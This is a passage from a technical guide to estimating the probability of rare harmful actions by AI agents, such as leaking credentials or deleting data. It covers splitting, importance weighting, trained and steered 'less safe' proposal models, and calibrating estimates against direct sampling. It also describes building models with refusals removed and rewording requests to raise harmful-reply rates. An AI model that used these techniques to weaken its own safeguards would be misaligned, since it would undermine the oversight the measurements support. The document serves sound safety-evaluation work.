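1. Write down the stages, the judge's instructions, the number of starts and the formula for the interval.
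2. Have one person run the whole task 4,000 times and count the leaks.
3. Have a second person, who doesn't know that count, make the staged estimate.
4. Compare the two figures and their errors.

The second person must not know the count, because people tend to look for mistakes while two figures disagree and stop once they agree.

The 4,000 full runs should contain about 108 leaks, which gives the measured leak rate a relative error of 9.5%. With 700 starts per stage, the staged estimate has a relative error of 10% if the prefixes are alike. The ratio of the two estimates then has an error of about 14%, so it should fall between 0.76 and 1.31 in 95% of tests if the staged procedure is unbiased. A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a bias of a factor of 1.5, which would result from a 14% bias at each of three stages.

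If the figures disagree, the full runs can also help to show why. The evaluator counts them twice, once for all leaks and once for leaks that passed through every stage. Then

estimate / leak rate = (estimate / rate of leaks through all stages) × (rate of leaks through all stages / leak rate).

The staged estimate divided by the rate of leaks that pass through all the stages tests the restarts and the sampling. That rate divided by the full leak rate is the share of leaks that the stages cover. If the staged estimate is 1.6%, the rate through all stages is 1.65% and the full leak rate is 2.7%, the ratios are 0.97 and 0.61. The restarts are working, but the stages miss 39% of leaks and need to be wider.

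She should repeat the test on several tasks. If her 95% intervals allow for the errors in both figures, about one comparison in twenty should fail by chance.

### Making the outcome rarer

Next she keeps the stages the same and makes the leak less likely, by a factor of about ten at each step. She could hide the password among more files, which lowers the first factor, and state the rule against outside transfers more clearly, which lowers the last. To estimate the leak rate with a relative error of 10%, direct sampling needs about 1,000 runs if the rate is 10%, 10,000 if it is 1%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. At the median of 460.8 seconds per run that Zhou and colleagues measured, 100,000 runs would take almost a year and a half of sandbox time.

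Suppose the ratio of the staged estimate to the direct rate is 0.97 at the first level, 0.85 at the second and 0.70 at the third. If this trend continues, the ratio at a rate of 1 in 100,000 will be about 0.5. But with an error of 14% on each ratio, the 95% interval for that prediction runs from 0.28 to 0.94, and the three ratios are also compatible with no drift. The evaluator needs smaller errors or more levels before she can correct for drift. Even then, the trend might change at rates lower than those she tested.

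An evaluator can test the method further by building a known chance into the environment. Suppose she sets up the task so that a file containing a credential appears at random in one run out of 1,000, and nothing else can lead to a leak. To measure the leak rate, she runs the task 5,000 times with the file always present and sees 100 leaks, a rate of 2%. The true rate with random placement is therefore 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000, and she has measured it to within about 10%. A colleague who doesn't know how often the file appears can then try to recover that figure by splitting. This tests whether splitting handles small probabilities correctly, but the low rate comes mostly from the file's placement, and the agent's own choices are still fairly common.

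The other method uses token probabilities. Yang and colleagues needed reference values for events as rare as one in a billion, such as a particular word appearing somewhere in a short text. They generated ordinary texts and, at every position before the word first appeared, recorded the probability that it would come next. Adding up these probabilities within each text and averaging the sums over many texts gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that the word appears. Every text contributes a small positive number, even if none contains the word. For the rarest events they report on GPT-2 Small, the reference values have an estimated error of 0.74%.

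For an agent, the equivalent event could be a call to one particular tool, such as "delete database". The evaluator would add up the probability of that tool's name wherever the agent is about to name a tool. This works well if the probability is tiny but similar in every run. But an agent that reasons first may decide whether to call the tool during its reasoning, so that the tool has a probability of 0.9 in one run out of a million and almost zero in the others. The sum then has nearly the same spread as a plain count of the calls, so using it gains the evaluator almost nothing.

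### The 2024 test on ten tasks

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed four ways to estimate how likely an agent is to complete a dangerous task, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They were measuring ability, so the rare event was success. Each method served as a fallback when the one before it found no successes:

1. Run the whole task many times.
2. Divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one with the earlier milestones already solved by a person, and multiply the success rates.
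3. At each step, draw N possible replies and have an expert choose one that makes progress, then charge the agent for the help.
4. Compute the probability that the agent would write a complete human solution, token by token.

The fourth is the fixed-sequence score described earlier, which gives only a lower bound. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the second and third on ten tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The tasks involved code, files, logic and arithmetic, and each had between two and eight milestones. For each task, they made 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone. For the main results, they drew each starting point from the agent's own runs that had passed the previous milestone, rather than using human-written starts. This makes their milestone method a form of splitting.

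The full runs were graded in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Under the other, only the final answer counted. The table covers six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
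| Debug a program | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Follow clues through folders | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate freon volumes | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence scripts | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under the strict grading, where only one of the ten tasks had a measured rate outside the 97.5% interval of its estimate. When only the final answer counted, seven of the measured rates were above their intervals. On the freon task, the milestone estimate was 0.96 times the strict rate, but the strict rate was only 0.64 times the rate of correct final answers. Nearly all of the error therefore came from runs that reached the correct answer without passing every milestone, which happens when a stage is unnecessary.

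Some of those runs may have followed the expected route. The agent had to submit its intermediate answers, so a run in which it did the work but submitted one that was wrong or out of order failed the strict grading, even if the final answer was right. A judge that reads the log for evidence of each stage would avoid this part of the error.

The count of seven also makes the method look slightly worse than it was. The intervals accounted for error in the milestone estimate but not in the full runs, where it is about four percentage points for a rate of 76% measured on 100 runs. The Collatz result missed its interval by less than one point and another task missed by less than two, so chance could explain both, but it can't explain the folder task, where the agent succeeded in 79% of full runs and the upper end of the interval was 47.7%.

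### Seven surviving runs

The only failure under the strict grading was the script task, where the agent had to modify a program, run it, and modify it again. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Continuations from those seven almost always failed, which produced the estimate of 0.1%, compared with a measured rate of 1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

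An estimate of 0.1% means that only one or two of the 100 continuations succeeded, while 4.3% means that about 60 did. If the true rate was 1%, about one in seven runs that passed the first milestone should have succeeded. Suppose one in seven of the agent's solutions to the first milestone always leads to success and the others never do. Seven saved runs then have a 34% chance of including none of the successful solutions, and adding continuations can't fix this because they all start from the same seven runs. The human-written start leads to an overestimate because it represents only the successful solutions.

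But the 1% comes from a single success in 100 full runs, so its 95% interval is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which includes both estimates. The experiment shows that estimates from the two kinds of start can differ by a factor of about 40, but 100 full runs were too few to show which was closer to the truth. A useful test at this rate would need about 10,000 full runs.

Most of the ten tasks had success rates between 20% and 96%, so they provide little evidence about rare events, and the estimate was least certain in the one rare case. Each run was also limited to 30 messages, and both models are far behind current ones, so the numbers may not apply to current agents, though the arithmetic of skipped stages applies to any agent.

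### Why the expert method fails

In the expert method, software draws N replies at each step and sorts them by the model's probability of writing them. The expert picks the first one she believes will make progress. If it is the i-th on the list, the method multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first reply, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

The factors 1/(i(i+1)) add up to 1, since each equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so they form a probability distribution over the positions i. Phuong and colleagues treated log₂(i(i+1)) as the number of bits the expert provides by choosing position i, and converted the bits back into a probability.

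A reply's position on the list isn't the probability of making progress. If every possible reply at some step makes progress, the true factor is 1, but the method assigns 1/2 when the expert chooses the first reply. The agent completed the doubling task, which had eight milestones, in 96% of full runs. But choosing the first reply at all eight gives (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, which matches the estimate in the table.

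Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion formula can fix this. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing a greeting, raises the task's bit count by at least one without making it noticeably harder. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, although the agent completes it far more often.

In principle, the method can also produce estimates that are too high. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the expert chose from 16 replies, so the smallest possible factor was 1/(16 × 17), or 1/272. If only one reply in a million makes progress and the expert sees one, the factor is far too large, which makes the estimate too high. If she sees none, the run fails, and the experiment left failed runs out of the average. In practice, all ten estimates were too low. Each task had only three expert-guided runs, but errors this large and consistent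 are hard to attribute to chance.

A more sensible factor is the share of replies that make progress, such as 12 out of 16. But the expert still has to continue from one of those 12, and if she always picks the best, the later steps will look too easy.

### Importance weighting

The correct charge for outside help is an importance weight, as it was for forced prefixes from a source with known probabilities. Suppose a different model, the *proposal*, produces the runs. It might be a copy of the agent's model with less safety training. With h, a and o again standing for the history, action and tool output, write p for the agent's probabilities, g for the proposal's and e for the environment's. The weight of a complete run is then

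w = [p(a1|h0) × e(o1|h0,a1) × p(a2|h1) × e(o2|h1,a2) × …] / [g(a1|h0) × e(o1|h0,a1) × g(a2|h1) × e(o2|h1,a2) × …].

Both models work in the same environment, so every factor e appears above and below the line and cancels. What remains is

w = [p(a1|h0)/g(a1|h0)] × [p(a2|h1)/g(a2|h1)] × …

The evaluator runs the proposal N times, adds up the weights of the harmful runs, and divides by N. On average this gives the agent's probability of harm, because each harmful run appears with probability g and has weight p/g. This holds as long as the proposal has some chance of producing every harmful run that the agent could produce.

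Angell and colleagues write out the same cancellation for conversations, where a simulated user replaces the environment, but they tested only single replies.

In the credential example, suppose the proposal leaks data in 10% of runs and every leak happens to have a weight of 0.0001. Then 1,000 runs give about 100 leaks and an estimate of 0.00001, with a relative error of 9.5%. Real weights vary. Yang and colleagues give the squared relative error as

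(1/N) × [(1−r)/r + V/r],

where r is the proposal's own rate of harm and V is the variance of the weights among harmful runs, divided by the square of their average. With V = 10 in this example, the relative error rises from 9.5% to about 33%.

V grows very quickly with the length of the run. As a rough approximation, suppose the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by 10%, independently of the other tokens. The logarithm of the weight is then a sum of small random terms, one per token, so its variance grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The table assumes the easiest case, in which the proposal causes harm in every run.

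| Tokens the proposal writes | Typical weight, as a share of the average | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 170 |
| 500 | 8% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 2.2 million |
| 2,000 | 0.005% | 49 billion |

For a harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which takes 10 million runs to estimate by direct sampling, weighting stops saving runs at about 1,150 tokens, which an agent can write in a few steps. The second column shows that most of the weights are far below the average, so an estimate from too few runs will usually be much too low, with no obvious sign that a few very large weights are missing.

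The evaluator can reduce the problem by using the proposal to generate less of the run. If the environment is restartable, she can combine weighting with splitting and use the proposal only for the stage that the agent almost never passes. For a step of 200 tokens, V in the rough model is only about 6. Each prefix that passes the stage keeps its weight, and she draws starting points for the next stage in proportion to those weights.

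She can also take half of the runs from the agent itself and half from the proposal, and weight each run by the agent's probability of producing it divided by the average of the two models' probabilities. No weight can then exceed 2, so the estimate is at least as precise as direct sampling with half the number of runs.

### Three ways to build a proposal or a trend

Published methods from 2026 differ mainly in how they make the harm more common. Angell and colleagues add a fixed vector to the model's activations, which requires no retraining. They choose three settings by matching the harmful replies in a first batch of samples: the vector's strength, the number of opening tokens the altered model writes, and how far to mix the altered model with the original. The first batch therefore has to contain some harmful replies.

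Iterative Unalignment, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains a small set of extra weights and needs no examples of the event. It repeats three steps:

1. Sample 128 texts from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the extra weights to raise a *surrogate*, a score that the model's token probabilities can supply even when the event hasn't occurred.
3. Apply a penalty for moving away from the original model, and make it stronger or weaker depending on how unequal the importance weights have become.

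After 300 rounds, they freeze the proposal and draw new samples for the estimate. A surrogate should score every version of the event highly, though it can score other things highly too. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the delete command alone, since the event can't happen without it. The same rule applies to choosing stages, and breaking it has the same result. If the surrogate leaves out a route to the event, the proposal undersamples that route, and the observed weights don't reveal the problem.

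Logit path extrapolation, also from 2026, uses no weights. It works with the original model and a version from which researchers have removed the tendency to refuse. At every token, it blends the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities. A setting α controls the blend, from 0 for the altered model to 1 for the original. The researchers measure the harm rate at values of α where harm is fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to α = 1.

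Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7. The line then predicts 1 in 100,000 at α = 1. If the slope is wrong by 10%, the prediction is wrong by a factor of two. A larger danger is that the relationship may not be a straight line. The researchers observed a straight line for harmful replies from Qwen 3 4B, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. It could easily fail if the altered and original models cause harm in different ways. Suppose the altered model leaks data only by email, while the original leaks it by email once in a million runs and through a bug report once in 100,000. The line may then predict only the email rate and miss ten elevenths of the risk.

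### What the 2026 tests measured

| Method | Models | Events | Result | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Unalignment | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | Given words or profanity in texts of up to 50 tokens, as rare as one in a billion | Median saving of 5,670 times in computation for the rarest single-word events | Mostly calculated from token probabilities |
| Steered activations (Angell and colleagues) | Five open chat models | Harmful replies, around 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | 10,000 samples per request |
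| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Models with one, two and four layers | One token as top choice, 1 in 100,000 to one in a billion | Ranking against other estimators depends on the error measure | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Logit path extrapolation | Qwen 3 4B | Harmful replies that never appeared in 100 tries | Up to 30 times fewer samples for ranking requests | 100,000 samples per request |

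None of these tests used an agent with tools. The rarest well-verified probabilities come from Yang and colleagues, who tested 319 events simple enough to have reliable reference values. Their accuracy target was loose, requiring estimates to come within a factor of ten of the reference value in 95% of repetitions. For one-word events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in texts of 50 tokens, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples to meet that target, compared with 92 million for direct sampling.

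The saving shrank for events with more parts. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was 196-fold in samples and 11-fold with training included. For the most common of these events, which had a probability of 0.66%, training made the method about 150 times less efficient than direct sampling. Every event needs its own proposal, trained on 38,400 samples. If each sample were an agent run of 460.8 seconds, training would take about seven months of sandbox time before the first estimate.

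The reference values for the other methods are weaker. Angell and colleagues' comparison uses 10,000 samples, in which a 1-in-10,000 event is expected only once, so it can't confirm estimates for anything much rarer. They report smaller figures, including one of 5 in a trillion, but these come from the weights alone. Parulekar and Liu use reference values based on 4.3 billion inputs. These would contain only about four instances of a one-in-a-billion event, so the reference value for such an event would have an error of nearly 50%.

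The strongest competing method in Parulekar and Liu's comparison splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which also wrongly assumes that the parts are independent. This method tends to overestimate, and its error was largest for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low because the fitted distribution didn't match the real one in its tails.

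The researchers tested how well logit path extrapolation separates requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never complied with. This measures ranking, and a method can rank requests well while getting every probability wrong by the same factor, so the 30-fold saving doesn't apply to estimating the probability of any one request.

A fifth approach, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cuts a finished text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the result so that successive texts tend to become more unusual. The approach was developed on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their one-word events, it was accurate at moderate rates but found no instance of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the computation used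 by their own method.

The tests therefore give evaluators of agents little reason to expect thousandfold savings. They used short texts, for which the weights stay manageable. Angell and colleagues altered only the opening tokens, which probably suits chat replies because a model often refuses or complies in its first few words, but an agent may decide to use a password at its thirtieth step.

### Choosing a method

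The choice depends mostly on what the evaluator can do with the agent and its environment.

| What she has | Method to use | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs only | Direct sampling, with an upper bound of 3/N if no harm occurs | Whether the judge misses harmful runs |
| An environment she can save and restart | Splitting from the agent's own prefixes | Skipped stages, and too few distinct ancestors |
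| A restartable environment, but a stage that no run reaches | Forced prefixes for the continuation, full runs for a bound on reaching the stage | Whether the agent would write such prefixes |
| Token probabilities and a less safe variant | Importance weighting, if the variant writes only a few hundred tokens | A few weights that dominate the total |
| Token probabilities and the means to train the model | A trained proposal, as in Iterative Unalignment | Routes that the surrogate neglects |
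| Full access to two related models, and only a rough answer needed | Logit path extrapolation | Whether the line holds at known rates |
| A restartable environment, token probabilities and a variant | Splitting, with weighting at the hardest stage | Both sets of problems |

Splitting is the best starting point for an agent that uses tools over many steps, because its error doesn't grow with the number of tokens in a stage. Direct sampling is better for anything more common than about 1 in 1,000, because it needs no stages and makes no assumptions about restarts.

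An evaluator who can run two methods should choose two that miss different kinds of leaks. Splitting misses leaks that skip a stage. Weighting doesn't depend on stages, but it misses leaks that the proposal distribution never produces. If the two estimates agree, that is better evidence than a second run of either method.

### Reporting the result

A probability also depends on the exact wording of the task. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from 9.3 in 10 million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. An estimate for one prompt may therefore be almost useless for predicting the risk when someone words the same task differently.

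An evaluator can cover a range of tasks by sampling many of them and estimating each one's probability of harm. If F is the share of tasks whose probability is below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new tasks exceeds it is 1 − F^n. With F = 0.99 and 100 new tasks, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues used this method to predict the worst cases among 70% of their reworded requests from the other 30%, and the forecasts were close. The method requires new tasks to resemble the sampled ones.

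A reader can judge an estimate only if the report states:

- **The agent:** the model version, sampling settings, software, tools and step limit.
- **The tasks:** how the evaluator chose them, how many there were, and how much the estimates differed between them.
- **The environment:** which parts were real, restored or simulated.
- **The harm:** its exact definition, who or what judged it, and the judge's rate of false positives and misses at the final stage.
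- **The stages:** their definitions, whether the evaluator fixed them before collecting the data, and how often harm occurred without passing through them.
- **The prefixes:** whether the agent produced them or someone else wrote them, and how the evaluator chose among them.
- **The counts:** starts and successes at every stage, and the number of distinct first-stage runs behind the harmful outcomes.
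- **The weights, if any:** the proposal, the number of harmful runs it produced, and the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight.
- **The uncertainty:** the interval, the method behind it, and any repetitions that gave zero.
- **The calibration:** the staged and direct rates at every level tested, including the failures, and the rarest level at which the evaluator could compare them.
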